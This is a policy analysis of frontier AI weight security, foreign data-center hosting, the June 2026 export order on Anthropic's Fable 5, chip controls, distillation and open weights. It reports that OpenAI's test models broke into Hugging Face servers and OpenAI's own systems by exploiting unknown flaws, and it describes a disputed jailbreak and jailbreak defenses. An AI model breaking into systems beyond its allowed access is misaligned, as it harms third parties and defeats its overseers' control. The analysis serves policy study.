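The first leak was of Meta's LLaMA, in March 2023. Someone posted the weights online about a week after Meta released them to researchers who had applied for access. The second, in January 2024, was of a model from the French company Mistral. Its chief executive said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. Both developers had deliberately given other people a copy, which is probably why the safety report does not count the leaks as thefts.

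The other documented cases involve documents, passwords or conversations. They are still useful because they show routes that a thief could use for weights.

| Incident | What left, or was exposed | Where it was | How | Would a hosting rule have mattered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | With researchers Meta had approved | A recipient apparently shared them | A limit on who could hold a copy might have; a list of countries probably not |
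| Mistral, 2024 | Weights | With a customer | The customer's employee leaked them | Security conditions for the customer might have |
| Google, 2022–2023 | More than 2,000 pages of trade secrets | Google's network | An engineer uploaded them to a personal account | No |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Hundreds of stored secrets at OpenAI; 41 Hugging Face servers | The companies' own systems | OpenAI's models exploited unknown software flaws | No |
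| OpenAI, October 2026 (alleged) | Conversations | A conference room | An engineer hid a recording device | No |

Linwei Ding, the engineer in the Google case, was convicted in January 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty*, he stole the documents over about a year while working for the company. Prosecutors did not accuse him of stealing weights, but an employee who can upload thousands of pages unnoticed might also be able to upload a model in pieces, unless the company limits outgoing traffic as BIS and RAND proposed.

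The charges in the OpenAI case are recent and untested in court. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials believe the engineer wanted to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. Such recordings would help a rival learn how to train a model, but would not give it the model itself.

OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face without anyone intending a theft. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and also got into OpenAI's own systems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). The secrets they reached there could enable credential theft, since "secrets" in computing usually means passwords and access keys.

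Mistral had another leak in May 2026. In September, someone offered code for sale that closely resembled the leaked material, and Mistral denied a new breach (Amir, 2026, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*). Amir's report concerns code and gives no reason to think the seller had weights.

Distillation, the form of copying that American agencies have documented in most detail, takes place through ordinary access to the models. A September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI describes how Chinese companies sent their requests through APIs and cloud services, so the location of the weights made little difference.

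This record is too small to show whether weights are more likely to be stolen from foreign sites. It includes only two leaks of weights from leading developers, and both models were too small for the storage rule to have covered them. Until recently, developers also kept most of their best closed weights at home, so thieves have had few chances to steal them from foreign data centers.

The lack of confirmed thefts is not very reassuring either. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Top state hacking groups usually go unnoticed for years.

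A calculation with invented figures shows how much unreported thefts matter. Suppose five developers each face a 10 percent chance of having their weights stolen each year for three years, and these risks are independent. The chance that no weights are stolen is 0.9^15, or about 21 percent, so three years without a theft would be some evidence that the real risk was lower. But if only one theft in ten becomes public, the chance of no publicly known theft is 0.99^15, or about 86 percent. We would then expect to see no thefts whether the risk was 10 percent a year or almost zero.

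### What experts have estimated

Because the record contains so little evidence, the best available evidence is expert judgment. For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry. It asked them to score how feasible each method of attack was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then showed them provisional scores, asked for corrections and held workshops to debate the scores. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods.

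A RAND score is the rough likelihood that a single operation using a given method would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND also counted an attack as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights without reaching them. A score of 5 therefore doesn't mean that a leading lab will probably lose its model, and the scores can't be multiplied to get an annual probability of theft.

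The experts largely agreed about software flaws, passwords and other digital attacks, which mostly work from anywhere. Their answers varied widely on physical access, suppliers and human intelligence, and they agreed less about state attackers than about weaker ones. These are the subjects on which a government would most need reliable estimates before banning hosting in a particular country.

They did broadly agree that insiders are a significant source of risk. A later RAND study, published in 2026, covered algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model. Its participants also rated human intelligence and weaknesses in personnel and procedures as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across documents, conversations and people's memories, so these ratings probably overstate the danger to weights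 that a company keeps in a few guarded places.

Neither RAND study compares one country with another. Later papers in a series from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, are supposed to assess how likely and how severe different threats are, and how they vary with the host country, the operator and the kind of work a site does. The first paper, *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, came out in August 2026. The series will run for nine months and is funded by Google's philanthropic arm.

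### The effect of one more site

Without good estimates, a simple model can at least show which numbers matter. Let P be the probability that someone steals a model's weights in some period, such as a year:

P = 1 − (1 − c) × Π(1 − p_i)

Here c is the probability of a breach that works from anywhere, such as a stolen administrator's password that opens the developer's central storage. Each p_i is the probability of a theft that depends on site i, and Π means the terms for all the sites are multiplied together. The result is 1 minus the probability that none of these happens.

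In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten home sites, each with a 0.5 percent risk of theft, and c, the risk that does not depend on any particular site, is 10 percent. The chance that the weights are not stolen from any site is 0.995^10, or 95.1 percent. Multiplying by 0.9 to account for c gives 85.6 percent, so P, the total risk of theft, is 14.4 percent. About two thirds of that risk comes from c.

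Now the developer considers one foreign site.

| Sites | P if c is 10% | P if c is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten home sites at 0.5% each | 14.4% | 5.8% |
| Plus an eleventh home site at 0.5% | 14.8% | 6.3% |
| Plus a foreign site at 5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Plus the same foreign site, hardened to 1% | 15.3% | 6.8% |
| Plus a foreign site at 30% | 40.1% | 34.1% |

A new site with risk q always adds (1 − P) × q to the total risk, where P is the total before the site opened. For the site at 5 percent, this is 85.6 percent of 5, or about 4.3 percentage points. Banning the site would avoid all of this increase. Hardening it would avoid 3.4 points, about four fifths of the increase, and the developer could still serve its customers from there.

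The gap is even smaller if the developer responds to the ban by building another data center at home. P would then be 14.8 percent, only half a point less than with the hardened foreign site. The developer could also keep the foreign site as it is and spend the money on central security. Halving c to 5 percent would lower P to 14.2 percent, slightly less than under the ban.

Location matters more in relative terms when c is small. With c at 1 percent, the unhardened foreign site nearly doubles the total risk, from 5.8 to 10.5 percent. A developer that has already closed off most remote attacks therefore has more reason to be selective about sites than one whose engineers still keep weights on their laptops. The foreign site adds about the same number of percentage points to either developer's risk, though.

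A ban looks much better when the foreign risk is large and hardening cannot remove it, and the second condition matters more. A foreign site with a 30 percent risk of theft raises P to about 40 percent if c is 10 percent, and no improvement at home could bring P below 30 percent. If most of the foreign risk comes from criminals and dishonest technicians, better guards and hardware might reduce it to 1 percent. If it comes from the host state's power to order the operator to hand over a copy, the same measures might only reduce it to 20 percent, and P would still be 31.5 percent.

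Nobody knows the value of c, but a recent break-in suggests that it is not tiny. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face needed at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Epoch AI argues that expert assessments and cybersecurity tests had already given good reason to expect this capability. If attackers can find such flaws cheaply with AI, the risk rises at every site connected to the internet, at home and abroad. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix the flaws first, so the long-run effect on c is unclear.

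The formula treats the risks as independent, but the same spy agency may be behind several of them. An agency that cannot get into a hardened site in Abu Dhabi may put more effort into Virginia, and then both the ban and the hardening would reduce the risk of theft by less than the table indicates.

A foreign site can also increase c. If its computers have trusted access to the developer's central network, an intruder at the site may be able to use them to reach everything else. If the hardened site raised c from 10 to 12 percent, P would be 17.1 percent instead of 15.3, and the connection would add twice as much risk as the site's own copy of the weights. A developer should therefore keep a foreign site's network separate from its own, and a good hosting rule would cover this separation as well as guards and windows.

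### The arguments for keeping copies at home

The Brookings paper gives four reasons for caution about advanced data centers abroad: theft by spies or insiders, the host state's legal powers, long-term dependence on the host, and physical attack. It says none of these necessarily makes foreign hosting unacceptable. Only some of them concern theft, and there is a reasonable reply to each of those.

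The strongest argument for restriction is that a host state can more easily get physical access to the servers. A foreign intelligence service that wants to open a server in Virginia has to get its people past the guards while evading the FBI, but a host state can send its own officials to the site. RAND's list of methods includes armed break-in and military takeover, which are more plausible in some countries than others. Iran's drone attacks on data centers in the Gulf damaged buildings and did not involve theft of weights, but they show that a site can end up in a war zone.

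Supporters of foreign hosting can reply that home sites are exposed too. Ding worked for Google in the United States, and the alleged recording device was in one of OpenAI's own rooms. RAND points out that attackers have breached several American intelligence agencies and nuclear power plants, which presumably took security more seriously than most cloud companies do. These cases are a good reason to worry about home sites, but they do not make the risks equal, because at home the developer and the police are normally on the same side against a foreign spy.

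Whether weights are safer at home also depends on which country is home. A French developer that fears American surveillance would be less exposed to it in Paris than in Virginia, and a developer that fears its own government may be safest keeping some copies abroad. American policymakers have no reason to take this into account, but other governments may.

Host governments can also coerce staff. A technician whose family lives in the host country can hardly refuse a request from its security service, and may not be allowed to tell the employer. Sites at home face this risk too, because governments can threaten the relatives of employees who have moved to California. A developer can reduce the risk abroad by having local staff repair power supplies and cooling systems without ever giving them access that would let them read the weights. This is weaker protection against a technician who can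 attach a device to the memory, as the attacks on confidential computing showed.

The third argument is that legal recourse is weaker abroad. American prosecutors could charge Ding and try him in an American court. If an official of the host state had taken the documents, local prosecutors would be unlikely to bring a case, and the United States might be unable to arrest anyone. The threat of prison probably deters ordinary employees, and the threat of losing access to American chips deters companies, but neither gets stolen weights back. Legal recourse therefore matters most for thieves who have something to lose in the developer's country, and very little for an intelligence service.

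Finally, each working copy gives thieves another chance. Five foreign sites, each hardened to a 1 percent risk of theft, would raise P in the example to 18.6 percent, almost the same as one unhardened site at 5 percent would. A country-by-country review can miss this because each of the five applications would look acceptable on its own.

Hosting a model at several sites keeps a service running when a flood, a power failure or a missile shuts down one of them. Preserving the model is a poor reason to add working copies, since an encrypted backup can preserve it without exposing the weights, as long as the key is stored elsewhere. The developer has to weigh the value of uninterrupted service in a region against the additional risk of theft there.

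Allies may also guard some sites better than American companies guard theirs. A purpose-built center in Norway with vetted staff and help from the national security service could easily be safer than rented space in Texas. Outsiders can't check this, because labs do not publish the security level of each site. Brookings also warns that close allies have their own intelligence laws and legal powers over data, which do not always match American interests. The risk that an ally would order a developer to hand over weights is probably small, and the U.S. government could help an American developer contest the order.

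RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) offers a more detailed design for governments that want both foreign sites and strong security. It proposes purpose-built facilities that could run finished models at SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states. The facilities would divide the system into strictly separate parts and use data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most important components. RAND says builders could do this today with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it thought SL5 was not yet possible.

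These centers would have limited connections, fixed software and little physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. They would not suit a company that changes its models every few weeks and serves millions of people. An allied government could use one for its own sensitive work without relying on a server in the United States. The host state could still ignore the restrictions on who may enter, so the centers would suit an ally much better than a country whose government might want the weights.

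Brookings suggests deciding which kinds of work can go to which countries, and under what conditions. It considers foreign sites used to develop new models especially sensitive, including those that run models for research. Such a site may hold weights more capable than any the public can use, along with the training data and software that produced them. A site that serves customers with a model released a year ago has less worth stealing, and it benefits most from being near its users. A developer could therefore accept a 5 percent risk of theft for the older model but keep the new one at home, because its theft would do far more damage.

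## Misuse, remote access and open models

A user can do harm with a model's answers alone, without stealing the weights to run it in private. Someone who wants help breaking into a hospital's computers can open an account and ask, whether the model runs in Virginia or Abu Dhabi. Developers and governments therefore try to limit misuse by controlling who may use a model and what it will do for them.

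Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, filter questions and answers, keep records and close suspicious accounts. Some users look for ways around these safeguards, called jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unlock many forbidden abilities, from narrow ones, which work only in specific circumstances. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently prevent every jailbreak, so it tries to make them narrow or hard to find and to shut down attacks quickly. It keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days partly for this purpose.

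These safeguards work equally well in any country if the developer or a partner it trusts runs the machines. They are weaker on a disconnected installation, where the developer sees no records, and someone with a stolen copy can remove them entirely. The risk of misuse therefore depends more on who operates a foreign site than on which country it is in.

### The orders of June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which was essentially its powerful Mythos model with added guardrails, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Days later, on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The department counted use by any foreign person as one of these, including use by foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

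Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

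The department sent the letter under its power to tell a single company that it needs a license. Officials had often used this power to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this order's breadth unprecedented. It also reports speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February.

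On June 26, a second letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained offline. The same day, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its next models first to a small group of partners.

Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models in a third letter on June 30. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his statement that a license was "no longer required". The controls had lasted 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

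### Is remote use an export?

Commerce gave two legal grounds for the June 12 letter. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows BIS to require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about those services, but finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person worldwide.

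A broader problem was that BIS had long said that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2009, in answer to a company's question about grid and cloud computing, BIS concluded that the export regulations do not apply to the service of providing computing capacity (BIS, 2009). It repeated this in November 2014 in answer to a question about online stores whose customers run programs in the cloud without downloading them. Companies relied on these two opinions and a third from 2011, and all three were still on the BIS website when Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic.

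Rozenshtein considers three things officials might have meant to control. Of these, the weights fit export law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. Controlling them would therefore have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the flaw.

Officials might instead have meant particular answers from the models. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and working attack code might qualify, but Mayer Brown points out that the letter identified no such items. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the department named the models themselves, and that answers that did not yet exist could hardly have been released.

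Commerce was left with the broadest reading, that using the model is itself an export. For foreigners inside the United States, an export requires a "release" of technology or source code. According to the Harvard essay, BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it reveals nothing about the technology. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or code. Under the published rules, Anthropic would have had the better argument in court, at least against a blanket order.

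Congress has been considering a bill that would give BIS clearer authority to regulate foreigners' remote access, over the internet or through cloud services, to items that the export regulations cover. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The revised bill was still pending at the end of June.

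Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both see the bill as a sign that current law does not cover remote access. Supporters can answer that Congress sometimes confirms a power an agency already has, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes the bill as a clarification. IAPS also thinks the Senate version, S. 3519, defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill's scope matters for AI models because a law limited to rented chips would not affect ordinary chatbot use, while one covering every item under the regulations might let BIS do by ordinary regulation what it did by letter in June. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports opposition from industry groups and from foreign governments wary of such broad power over an international service.

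On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction. Legion also argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, which gave Legion the practical result it wanted. Courts usually dismiss challenges to a withdrawn order as moot unless the government is likely to repeat it, so the suit may never produce a ruling on whether remote use is an export.

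### The effect on allies

The order applied equally to Chinese intelligence officers and British hospitals. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* collects reactions from European politicians. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British companies were testing. The think tank CEPA argues that the order hurt defenders of computer systems, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors.

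Both politicians' complaints support the case for sovereign AI, but a local copy of an American model would not have solved their problem. The license requirement covered reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so a copy in Frankfurt would have been subject to it. No supplier can remotely switch off a disconnected installation, but its operator would still have risked breaking American law by continuing to use the model.

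To be safe from such an order, a government would need a model whose supplier has no legal or technical hold over it. In practice this means a domestic model or an open-weight one.

### Renting chips from a distance

The June order covered people using an American model, while the control BIS issued in November covers companies using American chips, whatever model they run.

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that this requirement covers these companies' subsidiaries in other countries, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could not buy the chips without a license, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian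 data center because BIS did not treat computing services as exports.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that repealed the category for closed weights. BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

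TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 36,000 TPP. The table applies the same formula to Nvidia's published speeds for three chips.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
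| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 54,000–60,000 | 200–220 |

The threshold of 12 million TPP is low for a modern data center, at under 2 percent of the allowance that one vetted company would have had in a single unlisted country in early 2025. It limits training much more than inference. A cluster at the threshold performs 1.5 × 10^18 8-bit operations a second, so it would need more than two years at full speed to reach the 10^26 operations of the old storage rule. But 333 B200 chips fill 41 servers of eight, and each server has enough memory for a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. A Chinese company could therefore run about 40 copies of a very large model without reaching the threshold.

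Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among connected sites. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance work and replicate data as a single system. Two linked sites that each rented 150 B300 chips to Chinese customers would together exceed the limit. Ten independent sites could each stay below it, which would work poorly for training a large model but well enough for answering users' questions.

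The license requirement also covers later changes in use. If a Malaysian company bought chips to serve local banks and then rented them to a Chinese lab, the change could require a license even if the company had not taken part in the original export. Foreign server makers cannot rely on the usual exemption for products with a small share of American content.

Data centers already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS warns that those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". This threat is a practical way to influence a foreign company that already has its chips, because it will eventually need new ones. It would have less effect on a company that planned to close or switch to Chinese chips.

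The separate license requirement for the five added countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) generally applies even to a data center with no Chinese customers. BIS uses this requirement to stop smuggling. It uses the control on remote computing to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that stay in place.

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research company, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese labs may train at home and run their models abroad, which would fit a threshold that allows much more inference than training.

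This is a control on chips, and it works quite differently from a rule on weights or the June order.

| | Storage rule (2025) | June 2026 order | Remote-computing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needed a license | Sending covered closed weights abroad | Foreign persons' use of two named models, and any export of them | Chips for data centers that give certain companies much computing power |
| Whose nationality mattered | The company receiving the weights | Each user | The data center's customers and their parents |
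| A French bank using a closed model in Virginia | Unaffected | Blocked without a license | Unaffected |
| A Chinese lab renting 1,000 H200 chips in Malaysia | Unaffected | Unaffected | The chips need a license |

BIS also avoided the argument it had used against Anthropic. A chip crossing a border is plainly an export, so BIS can attach a condition about the chip's future customers without calling the rental itself an export. Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule substantially narrows the old cloud opinions but does not, on its face, overturn them.

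### Copying a model through its answers

A Chinese lab can also use an American model as a teacher, through distillation.

In February 2026 Anthropic said three Chinese labs had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google reported that month that one campaign had sent more than 100,000 prompts to its Gemini models, and OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to copy its models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have a commercial interest in tighter controls on Chinese rivals. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

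A limit on outgoing data would not have stopped this. Assuming an average of 2,000 tokens each, the answers in Anthropic's 16 million exchanges totaled 32 billion tokens, or about 128 gigabytes of text, an eighth the size of a one-terabyte weight file. Over six months, that is about 2,000 tokens a second, far below the 16,000 a second at which the storage rule would have required a narrow API, and the labs used the API anyway.

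Since the location of the weights makes little difference, the developer's main defenses are checking customers' identities, looking for patterns across many accounts and limiting how much each account can ask. A hosting arrangement can weaken these defenses. If a local partner handles the accounts, the developer may see only part of the pattern. Confidential computing that hides users' questions from the developer also hides a distillation campaign, and a customer with a disconnected installation can ask as many questions as its chips can answer. A developer that agrees to any of these arrangements should know its customer well and keep some limit on use that does not require reading the questions.

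Distillation might also give the government a better argument that remote access is an export. The Harvard essay predicts that Commerce will argue that letting customers use a model amounts to releasing it, because they can copy its abilities through its answers. It responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the machine-readable form. An engineer can do this with a lot of work, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner object code in the United States as an export of the source code. The comparison is a good argument against a ban on all foreign users, since few of them are distilling anything. It is less convincing for a customer who sends millions of carefully designed questions, and a narrower order against such customers would be easier to defend.

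A lab that distills a model still needs chips to train the copy, and the November rule limits the chips it can rent. But a smaller model takes much less computation to train. A training run of 10^24 operations would take about eight days at full speed on a cluster just below the threshold.

### Open-weight models

Controls on hosting or accessing closed models do not apply to weights that anyone can download, and no government can recall copies already downloaded.

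The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and companies can lawfully run them on American chips outside China. Suppose a Brazilian company downloads a model from the Chinese firm Alibaba and offers it to Brazilian shops. The Brazilian company may need a license for the chips because Brazil is one of the five added countries, but the model's origin makes no difference. If Alibaba rented the chips to serve the same shops, the remote-computing control would apply above the threshold. An open release therefore lets a Chinese lab spread its models on American chips abroad without renting them, although the local company will probably keep most of the revenue.

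Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, and in late 2026 the gap was still a matter of months. A criminal who steals the best closed model is that far ahead of one who downloads the best open model, so hosting rules mainly protect this lead. A few months can still matter when a model has a new ability to find software flaws, because defenders can use the time to fix them. The lead matters less for abilities that open models already have.

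Critics argue that strict hosting rules push customers toward open models. An Indonesian ministry that must keep its data at home and cannot get a local copy of an American model will probably run an open Chinese model on its own machines. American companies would lose the customer, and the safeguards that come with a hosted service would be lost too. Supporters can answer that such a ministry might have chosen an open model anyway, since it is cheaper and nobody can withdraw it. Many other customers only want the best answers and can get them over the network.

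Both sides are probably right about different customers, and the argument is strongest where residency laws are strict and the gap in quality is small. The June shutdown strengthened the case for open models among more customers by showing that even those in allied countries could lose a closed model within hours. But the politicians' reactions are weak evidence of what companies will buy, and an order that interrupts service gives customers more reason to switch than a hosting rule that leaves the service running.

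Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the United States would do better to regulate AI at home. The availability of open-weight models supports the first claim, at least for capabilities more than a few months old. Domestic regulation does not solve the problem either, because American law has little effect on what a Chinese lab publishes or what someone abroad does with the downloaded model.

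### Weights and the First Amendment

The storage rule excluded published weights, so it did not settle whether the government could require an American company to get a license before publishing a dangerous model's weights. Such a requirement could conflict with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people ask permission before they publish.

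The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licenses to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the requirement because he wanted to publish an encryption program. A panel of federal appeals judges ruled for him in 1999, treating source code as speech, but the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. In 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

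Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because programmers can read source code but nobody can read a trillion numbers and learn what the author meant. Defenders of open models can reply that researchers study, modify and discuss published weights, and that the First Amendment also protects works few people understand. Courts may also separate what a file expresses from what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on posting it, because the ban targeted the program's function. The government could make the same argument about a model that helps people attack hospitals, though it would have to show that the restriction was no broader than necessary.

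Existing law partly reflects these concerns. The export regulations generally exclude published information and software, and the Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have used an exclusion for widely distributed software against the June order. A separate law on economic sanctions, the Berman Amendment, bars the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials". Legion argued in its suit that Fable and its answers are such materials. The Export Control Reform Act has no equivalent clause, so a challenge to a license requirement for weights under that act would depend more on the Constitution.

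Courts would probably uphold a well-drafted rule requiring a license to host closed weights abroad, but a similar restriction on publishing open weights would face a serious free speech challenge. The claim against the hosting rule is much weaker because a developer that sends an encrypted copy to its own servers in Dubai isn't telling the public anything, and it can still publish research about the model.
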